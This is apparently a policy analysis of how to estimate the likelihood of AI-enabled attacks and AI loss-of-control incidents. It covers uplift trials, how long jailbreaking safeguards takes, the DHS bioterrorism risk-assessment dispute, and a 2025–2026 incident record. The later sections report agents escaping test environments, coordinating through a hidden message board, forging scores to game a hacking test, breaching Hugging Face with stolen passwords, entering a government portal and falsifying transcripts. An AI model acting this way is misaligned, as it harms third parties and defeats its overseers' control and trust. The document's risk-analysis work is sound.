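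These trials tested AI as an adviser, with a person carrying out each step. If an agent can complete the attack itself, a novice may need only to choose a target and start the agent. The novice's chance of success could then be close to the agent's own, which is now high on some of AISI's simulated networks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), a companion to the RAND trial, compares agents directly with people. It recommends tests with active defenders because simpler tests are now too easy for the systems. In such a test, a novice using an agent might do much worse than an expert who uses the same agent and knows how to avoid attention.

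### Developers' decisions about weapons

Before anyone can run a long trial, developers have to decide what protection a model needs. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

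Both judgements could be right, since a model may help a capable team with known methods without enabling it to invent a new weapon. Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had similarly mixed results. In written exercises, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. AI substantially improved the planning, but the results do not show how many of the biologists could have carried out a plan.

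OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical, in September 2026. The evidence for that rating is mostly about what the model can do alone, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software. This is a sensible basis for rating a model that needs little human help, but it doesn't show how much the model would add to a skilled hacking group that already finds such flaws.

Neither company's decision gives an uplift ratio. Someone estimating the likelihood of an attack would need one for novices and another for experts.

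### How testers measure safeguards

Uplift from a model without safeguards matters only if attackers can get such a model or bypass the safeguards on another. Red teams test how hard safeguards are to bypass by looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of making requests that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. AISI found one for every system it had tested by late 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

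Some systems' safeguards now take longer to get past. In biological misuse tests of two models released six months apart, an AISI expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older model's safeguards with a publicly known method. Getting past the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method. Testers of other recent systems still succeeded with basic, widely available methods. Safeguards usually protected better against biological misuse than against other misuse.

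In data from a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. An attacker can choose the most weakly protected model that is good enough for the job, so one developer's stronger safeguards may reduce the total risk very little.

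Time-to-break measures the effort an attacker needs, and converting it into a probability requires knowing who is attacking and how long they will keep trying. If the average time needed is T and the chance of success is the same in every minute, an attacker who tries for a time t succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−t/T). The table uses averages of 10 minutes and seven hours for an expert, and assumes that a novice takes ten times as long.

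| Time spent trying | Expert, older safeguards | Expert, newer safeguards | Novice, newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 40 hours | about 100% | 99.7% | 44% |

The newer safeguards would stop most people who gave up after an hour but almost no expert who worked for a week. The averages are uncertain because each comes from a single search. Under the same assumption, if the two models were equally hard to break, the newer one would take at least 42 times as long about 2% of the time by chance alone. A real improvement is likely, but it could be far smaller or larger than fortyfold.

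Attackers can also share a jailbreak, so until the developer blocks it, others don't have to spend seven hours finding their own. Monitoring makes attacks harder, because a developer that notices repeated attempts can close the account. If noticing an attack and succeeding at one each take seven hours on average, the attacker succeeds first half the time. But someone who can open a new account gets another try. A useful safeguard test would therefore also measure how quickly the developer detects attacks and repairs weaknesses.

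### Open and stolen weights

Time-to-break matters much less for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train away a model's refusals and switch off any separate filters. The developer cannot close an account or fix a copy that someone else is running. AISI has seen early signs that removing harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but how well this works in practice is unclear. A programme should therefore estimate uplift from an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards.

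Open-weight models limit how long safeguards on closed models can hold back misuse. If open-weight models match the closed ones after six months, good safeguards delay general access to a capability by about six months. Vaccine makers, software companies and police can use that time to prepare. But an estimate of how likely an incident is in the coming year has to include the months after the open-weight models catch up.

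Stealing a closed model's weights would have much the same effect without any delay. The thief could remove the model's safeguards, although running the largest models would still require expensive hardware. The groups most able to steal weights, such as state intelligence services, already have many other resources, so uplift measured in novices would not apply to them. The chance of theft depends on the developer's security and on who tries, which uplift trials and red-team tests of safeguards do not measure.

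### Putting uplift into a risk model

Uplift and safeguard results fit together in one formula. If s is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, the overall chance of success for each attempt is:

s × (chance with the system) + (1 − s) × (chance without it)

The second part accounts for attackers who fail to get past the safeguards but can still use ordinary tools. With the chain's figures of 2% and 1%, a novice who spent 40 hours on the newer safeguards would have a 1.44% chance of success. With an open-weight model of the same ability, s is 100% and the chance is 2%.

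A ratio from a trial can replace the assumed doubling, but only for people and tasks similar to those in the trial. Multiplying the chain's 1% chance of success by the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 gives a range of 0.74% to 2.62%. The upper end of that interval could not apply to a team that already succeeds half the time, because its chance cannot more than double.

Analysts also need to know whether a ratio is for one task or a whole attack. If an attack required three tasks in a row and AI multiplied the conditional chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the overall chance by about 2.9. The laboratory trial showed no sign of this compounding, since the same statistical model put the ratio for all three core tasks at only 1.32. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

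For these reasons, a large uplift in a trial does not necessarily mean an equally large rise in attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

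## Can an adversary's choices be given a probability?

Researchers tell participants in uplift trials to attempt a task, whereas real attackers decide for themselves whether to attack, and choose the target, the method and perhaps an AI system. They can study the defences before they choose, so a terrorist attack on one city may become more likely because another has strengthened its buildings, which isn't true of an earthquake. The chance that attackers will use a particular AI system can therefore change when a different company changes its own product, even if the system itself stays the same.

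The US government has already tried to put probabilities on an adversary's choices about biological weapons. The dispute over its method is the closest precedent for the programme in S. 2938.

### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006

In 2004 President George W. Bush directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. The assessment ranked 28 pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, by the deaths expected from their use. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, to review the method. The council's committee published its report, *A Call for Change*, in 2008.

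DHS based its method on risk studies of nuclear reactors, including NUREG-1150. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the main technical chapter of the National Research Council's review, describes an event tree with 17 stages. The tree began with how often a terrorist group starts an attack, then branched into eight kinds of target, the 28 pathogens and toxins, and nine ways of spreading them. Later stages covered how the group obtained, produced, dried and transported the material. The authorities might stop the attack at four of the stages and might detect it at the end, and the other 12 stages were choices by the terrorists.

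Experts supplied a range of probabilities for each branch. A computer drew 500 sets of values from these ranges. For each set, it multiplied the probabilities along every path through the tree, then multiplied the result by the number of deaths at the end of the path. A typical path had a probability of about one in 10 billion, given that terrorists used that pathogen, and ended in tens of thousands of deaths, so it added only a few millionths of a death to the expected total. The largest tree for a single pathogen had 192,928 paths.

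The committee's main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, like the failure of a valve. If scientists discovered that a pathogen was ten times as deadly as they had thought, the model's estimate of deaths would rise, but its probability that terrorists would choose that pathogen would stay the same. That probability would also stay the same if the government stockpiled a vaccine. The committee wrote that it should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

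The committee also found a mathematical error in how DHS counted repeated attacks. After a successful attack, terrorists might keep attacking until they were stopped. If each further attack had a 90% chance of succeeding, the expected total would be 10 attacks. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement from its contractor gave 91. The committee doubted that even a correct formula would help, because the country's response to the first attack would change almost every probability in the tree.

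DHS divided the risk from each pathogen by the total and reported the 28 resulting shares, which added up to 1, not the absolute risks. If cheap detectors and quick quarantines cut the expected deaths from every pathogen to a third, as the committee imagined, none of the shares would change. An AI system that doubled the risk from every pathogen would also leave them unchanged. A programme that copied this format could not show Congress whether AI was making biological attacks more likely.

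### What DHS changed

DHS (2008) rejected the committee's overall verdict but accepted many of its suggestions. It had corrected the error in the formula for repeated attacks, and said the error had not affected the results. For the 2008 edition it adopted an improved way of calculating relative risk, which a committee member had helped to develop, but it still did not report absolute figures. DHS said that White House officials wanted relative risks, and that removing the division that produced them would take "a push of a button".

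DHS put off considering the committee's central proposal, new models of how terrorists make decisions, until the 2009 financial year. When the review came out, DHS also promised to include all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions, wording that left it to decide which recommendations qualified.

DHS argued that it had not ignored terrorists' intelligence, because the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered what terrorists want and how they make decisions. The analysts also had incomplete data on what terrorist groups had done. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel agreed with 75% to 80% of the priorities from the event tree. This suggests that most of the ranking didn't depend on the tree's details, but both analyses could have relied on the same mistaken assumptions about terrorists.

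### Models in which the attacker optimises

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offered three alternatives. The first came from the committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, who kept most of the event tree but assumed that terrorists would take the option with the highest expected damage wherever they had a choice. In the second, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The third used game theory, which studies decisions that depend on what other people decide.

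DHS replied that these models assume terrorists know too much. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict what a biological attack would do, so a terrorist group could hardly know which early choice would lead to the most deaths. Analysts would need to know what damage the terrorists expected, and DHS had no such data.

The alternatives also leave out the figure that S. 2938 most needs, the likelihood that somebody will attack. Parnell's model removes the stage for how often attacks begin, a change the committee also recommended for the event tree. The model can show which attack would be worst and which defence would help most, but it assumes that somebody will attack. The committee wrote that its approach did not require anyone to predict what terrorists would do.

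### The case for and against multiplying probabilities

Much work on terrorism calculates risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the three factors are often correlated and that the formula ignores this.

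Suppose a stadium is full half the time and empty the rest, and an attack would kill 1,000 people when it is full and nobody when it is empty. The average is 500 deaths per attack. If the chance of an attack in a year is 10% and every attack succeeds, the formula gives 50 expected deaths. But terrorists would choose a day when the stadium was full, so the right figure is 100. Now suppose a railway station has the same chance of attack, and an attack there would kill 700 people at any time. The formula gives 70 expected deaths for the station and so ranks it above the stadium, although the stadium is the greater risk.

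In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended probabilistic methods, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist, a storm or a machine. On this view, an analyst can give a probability for a terrorist's decision without knowing how the terrorist will reach it. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment and Ezell had helped prepare the DHS reply to the committee, while Parnell was promoting his own model at conferences.

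Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker can react to the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list might skip the top two, because the government will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack is ranked first, so a list in random order would have predicted the attack just as well.

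Even a secret estimate can mislead if the attacker learns something that the analyst doesn't know. In another example from Brown and Cox, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The government can defend heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The table shows the expected deaths under these assumptions.

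| What the attacker can find out | Chance of trying A | Chance of trying B | Expected deaths, heavy defence against B | Expected deaths, light defence against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis would predict an attack with plan B and lead the government to defend only against that plan. If the government doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means defending lightly against both plans.

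They also call the last row the lowest risk for the government, because there is a 28% chance that the attacker finds neither plan workable and gives up. But every attack that goes ahead in that row succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can find out nothing. An AI system that helps attackers check their plans could likewise reduce the number of attempts while increasing the number of successes. A programme that counted only attempts would then wrongly report that the danger had fallen.

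### What happens when one target becomes stronger

Suppose a group attacks one of two power stations each year, and a successful attack does $100 million of damage. An attack would succeed 50% of the time at North and 40% at South. Analysts estimate an 80% chance that the group will choose North. The government can either strengthen North a great deal or strengthen both stations somewhat, at the same cost.

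| Defence | Success at North | Success at South | Expected damage, choice fixed at 80% to 20% | Expected damage, attacker picks the weaker station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | $48 million | $50 million |
| Strengthen North | 10% | 40% | $16 million | $40 million |
| Strengthen both | 30% | 30% | $30 million | $30 million |

If the probability of an attack is treated as fixed, strengthening North appears to prevent $32 million of damage a year. It prevents only $10 million if the attacker switches to South. Strengthening both stations prevents $20 million against an attacker who switches, so it becomes the better choice.

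Real attackers probably fall between the two. If some always go to the weaker station and the rest stick to the 80–20 split, strengthening both stations is better when the first group makes up more than about 58% of attackers. The disagreement between DHS and the committee therefore matters most when analysts compare defences. An 80% estimate might be a good forecast for next year if both stations stay as they are, but it is wrong to keep using it after one of them has changed.

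### Switching between AI models

In the invented chain for weaponisation, groups using an AI system made 4.5 attempts a year and succeeded in 2% of them, giving 0.09 successful attacks a year. Suppose they all use model A. Their chance of success would be 1.8% with a rival, model B, and 1% with ordinary tools. The developer of A now adds safeguards that nobody can get past.

The rate would halve to 0.045 if the groups fell back on ordinary tools, but would fall only to 0.081 if they switched to model B. After that switch, the developer of A could truthfully say that the likelihood of anyone weaponising its system had fallen from 8.6% a year to zero. The likelihood for model B would have risen from zero to 7.8%, although nobody had altered it and every test would give the same result as before. S. 2938 calls for the likelihood of incidents "for a given advanced AI system", but evaluators could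 not calculate either figure here without information about the other system.

Safeguards on several models can also prevent more attacks together than the sum of what each prevents alone. Protecting A alone prevents 0.009 attacks a year, and protecting B alone prevents none, since nobody was using it. Protecting both prevents 0.045. A programme that assessed each model separately would miss most of that benefit. Any programme would also have to account for open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw.

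Attackers can compare AI models far more easily than pathogens. Someone can send the same request to five chatbots in an afternoon and see which ones answer. DHS's objection that terrorists don't know their best option is therefore weak when attackers are choosing between models, at least if they care mainly about refusals. It is stronger when they are choosing between plans, because a novice may not be able to tell a sound answer from a convincing mistake. An analyst could reasonably assume that most attackers will find the least protected model without assuming that they will choose the most damaging target.

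### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can sometimes observe intent, which testers can't. They could estimate how many groups want to carry out a serious attack, how many of those have the skill and money, and whether any are trying to obtain materials. The National Research Council noted that the detailed stages of the DHS tree might match the steps that the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center look for. A report that a group was learning to dry a pathogen could then change the estimate for one stage without requiring a new assessment.

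These counts cover only the groups the agencies know about. If they know of 15 groups and that is half of those that exist, the true number is 30 and the expected number of attacks doubles. An individual who decides to attack and tells nobody may never appear in the count. The agencies' estimates also go out of date when a new AI system gives the necessary skills to people who already had the intent.

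Much of this evidence would stay secret. Even the relative risks in the DHS assessment were classified. A published estimate of one group's intentions could reveal who supplied the information, and a published ranking of risks could help attackers choose what to attempt. Brown and Cox point out that some disclosure can instead deter attackers, because credible evidence of strong defences can make an attack look less worthwhile. That argument supports publishing, for instance, how long safeguards held, while keeping secret which requests eventually got past them.

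### Outputs that depend less on intent

A programme could avoid most of the guesswork about intent by reporting conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a novice who spends 40 hours on an attack will succeed. But an attacker's choices can affect even these. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who waits until success looks likely. If a company's monitoring fails on one day in ten and attackers can tell when, a tester who picks days at random will succeed 10% of the time, while patient attackers will succeed every time. The programme would need to report results under the worst conditions an attacker could wait for, as well as the average.

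Ranking scenarios requires less precision than giving them probabilities. Rankings can help officials decide which scenarios to examine first, but they are less useful for deciding how much to spend. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised the DHS process because it did not show how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats. A ranking would also need updating whenever the government acted on it, since strengthening defences against the top scenario could lead attackers to switch to the second.

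Measuring how much effort safeguards add for an attacker directly accounts for the attacker's option to switch models. Suppose the quickest way to get a piece of harmful help is to spend seven hours breaking model A's safeguards, and the next quickest is to spend ten hours breaking model B's. If A's developer makes its safeguards take ten times as long to break, a test of A alone shows an increase of 63 hours, but an attacker who can switch to B needs only three more hours than before.

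To measure this, a programme could give its red teams a goal and let them use any model they liked. The National Research Council recommended red teams as a fairly cheap way to discover what defenders had overlooked, provided the teams genuinely adopted the adversary's point of view. It warned that they find weaknesses but do not show which defence is the best investment. Similarly, analysts can use a figure of three hours to compare safeguards, but to convert it into a number of attacks prevented, they would have to know how many attackers would give up rather than spend three more hours.

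## What do known incidents say about frequency?

A count of real incidents would already reflect how many attackers gave up and how many agents stayed within their limits, so nobody would have to estimate these separately. Car insurers can set prices from past accidents because drivers report most serious accidents and insurers know roughly how many cars are on the road. Serious incidents involving AI agents are not yet reported as reliably, and nobody yet knows roughly how many agents are in use.

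### The record for 2025 and 2026

| What happened | When | First noticed | Made public | Affected | Unasked or directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude for espionage | September 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Directed |
| OpenAI agents filled a dormant wiki with posts | Around June 2026 | Unclear | 4 September 2026 | DSEwiki, a German site for software developers | Unasked |
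| OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 | September 2026 | Australian government | Unasked |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 8–13 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face, users of two other services | Unasked |
| Claude reached real systems from test environments | By summer 2026 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 | Owners of those systems | Told to attack simulated targets, reached real ones |
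| OpenAI agents got round barriers on US government sites | By September 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Agencies including the Census Bureau | Unasked |
| OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | About 15 minutes later | 25 September 2026 | The chatbot's operator | Unasked |
| Cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | November 2026 | 26 November 2026 | 27 November 2026 | The department and its users | Directed, AI's part unconfirmed |

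Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the agent in the Australian case gained unauthorised access to the portal while looking for figures on public spending on medicines. It opened some private files, but the Australian authorities said that it did not access anyone's personal data. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that the data agents took from American government sites was public. The problem was how the agents took the data and what they did next. In one case, they republished data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on another site. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

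The confirmed cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions is only a possible case of AI weaponisation. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department described a deliberate attempt to get into its systems and disclosed nothing about the source. Two days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not identified the tools or the attackers, and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

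There are many more incidents than the table shows. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". No court has yet tested the allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these cases public, and that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. The number of cases can't be compared with the number of organisations, because one case may affect a dozen organisations or none.

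### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented incident began in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that OpenAI let its agents access so that they could install software without using the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May 2026 an agent in training left a note there asking other agents to upload a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this.

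In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused Artifactory to fail. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents got onto the internet again through another previously unknown flaw.

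Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain what the agents were trying to do. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, but perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because that weakness is no use. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a new message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

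Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the secret strings. They wrongly believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject a forgery, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July an agent found working passwords that Hugging Face account holders had exposed online. The next day one agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files, and another agent got the servers to run its commands.

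In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one program on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The agents' chains of thought show that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. The attack faded on 12 July, largely because many of the runs had ended and the agents had found little that would help them cheat.

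Nobody at OpenAI stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to other agents that were attacking its own systems. Investigators found stolen Hugging Face passwords, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in, 12 days after the agents had first reached the internet.

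The sequence of events is well established, since OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately and found the same stolen passwords. The agents' motives are less certain. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the model that did most of the attacking. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments as far as the team could tell.

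### Turning a count into a rate

Suppose incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, and that m is the average number in a given period. The chance of seeing exactly k of them is then

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. This is the Poisson distribution. To work back from a count, statisticians look for the values of m that fit it. The lower limit is the m at which a count of k or more would have only a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the m at which a count of k or fewer would. With one incident, the lower limit solves 1 − e^(−m) = 0.025 and the upper limit solves e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025.

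| Incidents counted | Averages that fit (95% interval) | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 27 | 18 to 39 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 63 to 100 | 1.6 |

Anthropic found three cases in 141,000 runs, which gives a confidence interval for the rate of about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000 runs. The rate in AISI's runs of July 2026 was nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and counted every unsanctioned action, whereas Anthropic counted only escapes from environments that should have been closed.

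OpenAI's 80 cases come with no total number of test runs. A million runs would mean the company lost control in one run in 12,500, and 100 million would mean one in 1.25 million. The Poisson interval for a count of 80 spans a factor of only 1.6, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unknown number of runs. The newsletter AiNews reports that OpenAI's monitoring system has reviewed tens of millions of runs by coding agents inside the company. That figure can't be used as the total, because those runs are mostly ordinary programming and the 80 cases come from testing.

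No developer publishes the number of comparable runs. A useful count would need to be broken down by task, internet access and which safeguards were on.

The Hugging Face breach also shows that a frequency estimate depends heavily on whether it counts breaches, agents or actions. In that one breach, 700 agents took 17,600 actions. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents, 1.4% of them took part. The agents did not act independently, because they recruited each other, and over 90% of those active on the board during the main attack joined in. Treating them as independent would give an interval of 1.3% to 1.5%, which is too narrow. The breach is effectively a single event, so the average number of such breaches in a set of tests like this could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6.

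### Which way the errors run

OpenAI has 27 public cases but has reportedly admitted 80, so a rate based on the public cases would be about a third as high. Even the 80 include only cases that the company noticed. When OpenAI investigated the escape of 20 September, it found that other agents had used the same route and that its monitoring had not rated those cases as severe. According to Mediafax, when an agent had not found the information it was looking for, reviewers had sometimes assumed that it had failed to get out.

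Outsiders can find cases that a developer has not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the posts had stopped soon after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had known.

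Comparing two separately compiled lists of incidents gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a developer lists 80 incidents and outside researchers find 20, half of which are on the developer's list. If that list also contains half of all incidents, the true total is 160. This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists.

Late detection makes the most recent period look safest. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare access. If that were the average delay, and an undetected incident were equally likely to be found on any day, the developer would know of only about 23% of a month's incidents at the end of that month. At the end of three months, it would know of about 51% of the incidents from those three months. A steady rate would therefore look like a sharp recent fall until the missing cases were found.

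OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, which Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* says will take months. The review will probably find more incidents from earlier periods. Counting them by date of disclosure instead of occurrence would produce an apparent surge in late 2026 caused by the review.

The definition of an incident has also changed. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in publications such as system cards. OpenAI now publishes individual incidents and has a separate category, "agent spam", for unexpected activity such as posting information online. An episode that would have been briefly mentioned in a system card in 2025 could be reported as an incident in 2026.

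| Problem | Effect on the estimated rate | Effect on the apparent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported cases | Too low | A rise when reporting improves |
| Late detection | Too low, especially for recent months | A fall |
| Wider definition | Higher than under the old definition | A rise |
| Growing use | Too high if analysts divide by an old total of runs | More incidents, even at a constant rate |
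| Tests with safeguards off | Too high for ordinary use | Depends on how much testing developers do |

Growing use of AI also affects counts of weaponisation incidents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but it says that the weaknesses involved were not new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. More attackers may have started using AI, or each may be able to make more attempts, and a count of attacks does not distinguish between these explanations.

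Some of these errors make the estimated frequency too high and others make it too low, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The counts are safest to use as minimums. If OpenAI's admission is accurate, its agents escaped its control at least 80 times, even if the rate is unknown.

### Who collects the reports

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. A collection like this shows what kinds of incident occur, but a more thorough search might have found more of them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, keeps a record of incidents seen in public. The number it records will depend partly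 on how many people use agents and post about what went wrong.

Databases built from news reports are also hard to use for estimating frequency, because many articles are about dangers that have not materialised. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, classes a company's warning about its future models as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. The label is sensible, but an analyst who ignored it and counted every entry would record more danger each time a company issued a warning.

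Compulsory reports should be more complete than voluntary ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the deadlines in the European code of practice, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes the deadlines OpenAI set itself in September. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

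| Scheme | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | AI Office and national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services |
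| OpenAI's own policy | Misalignment that its reviewers decide to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |

The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident or, at OpenAI, finishes sorting it. They might have shortened the 30 days OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about the Medicare access, but not the preceding 54 days in which nobody had noticed it.

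The legal definitions also leave out much of what happened in 2026. Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki do not clearly fit any of the European categories. In California, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another part of the law, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round the developer's controls. That part applies only if the deception happens outside tests designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The American agencies' practices of October 2026 cover near-misses and control incidents without injuries, but they are voluntary, so a count based on them would partly reflect which organisations were willing to report.

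To calculate an incident rate from any of these reports, a government would also need regular totals of runs from every developer, including those with no incidents to report.

### From minor breaches to catastrophes

Even an exact rate of minor breaches would not be enough to work out the rate of catastrophic ones. Safety engineers have long hoped to find a fixed ratio between minor and serious accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Later researchers found that the ratio varies widely between industries and kinds of accident. Heinrich also had major injuries to count, while there has been no catastrophic AI incident from which to calculate a ratio.

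Analysts can instead fit a curve to the damage from smaller incidents and extend it. Suppose 100 incidents a year each cause at least $100,000 of damage, and the number of incidents follows a power law, falling by a factor of x^a when the damage is x times as great. Apollo Research's threshold between Deviation and Bounded Loss of Control is $1.4 billion, which is 14,000 times $100,000.

| Exponent a | Incidents a year above $1.4 billion | Average wait |
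|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 14 months |
| 1 | 0.007 | 140 years |
| 1.5 | 0.00006 | 17,000 years |

If analysts had measured the damage from only ten incidents and estimated that a was 1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7, which includes every value of a in the table. The calculation also assumes that large incidents are bigger versions of small ones. But an agent that buys the wrong thing has little in common with one that keeps itself running while governments try to shut it down, so the first kind of incident could disappear without making the second any less likely.

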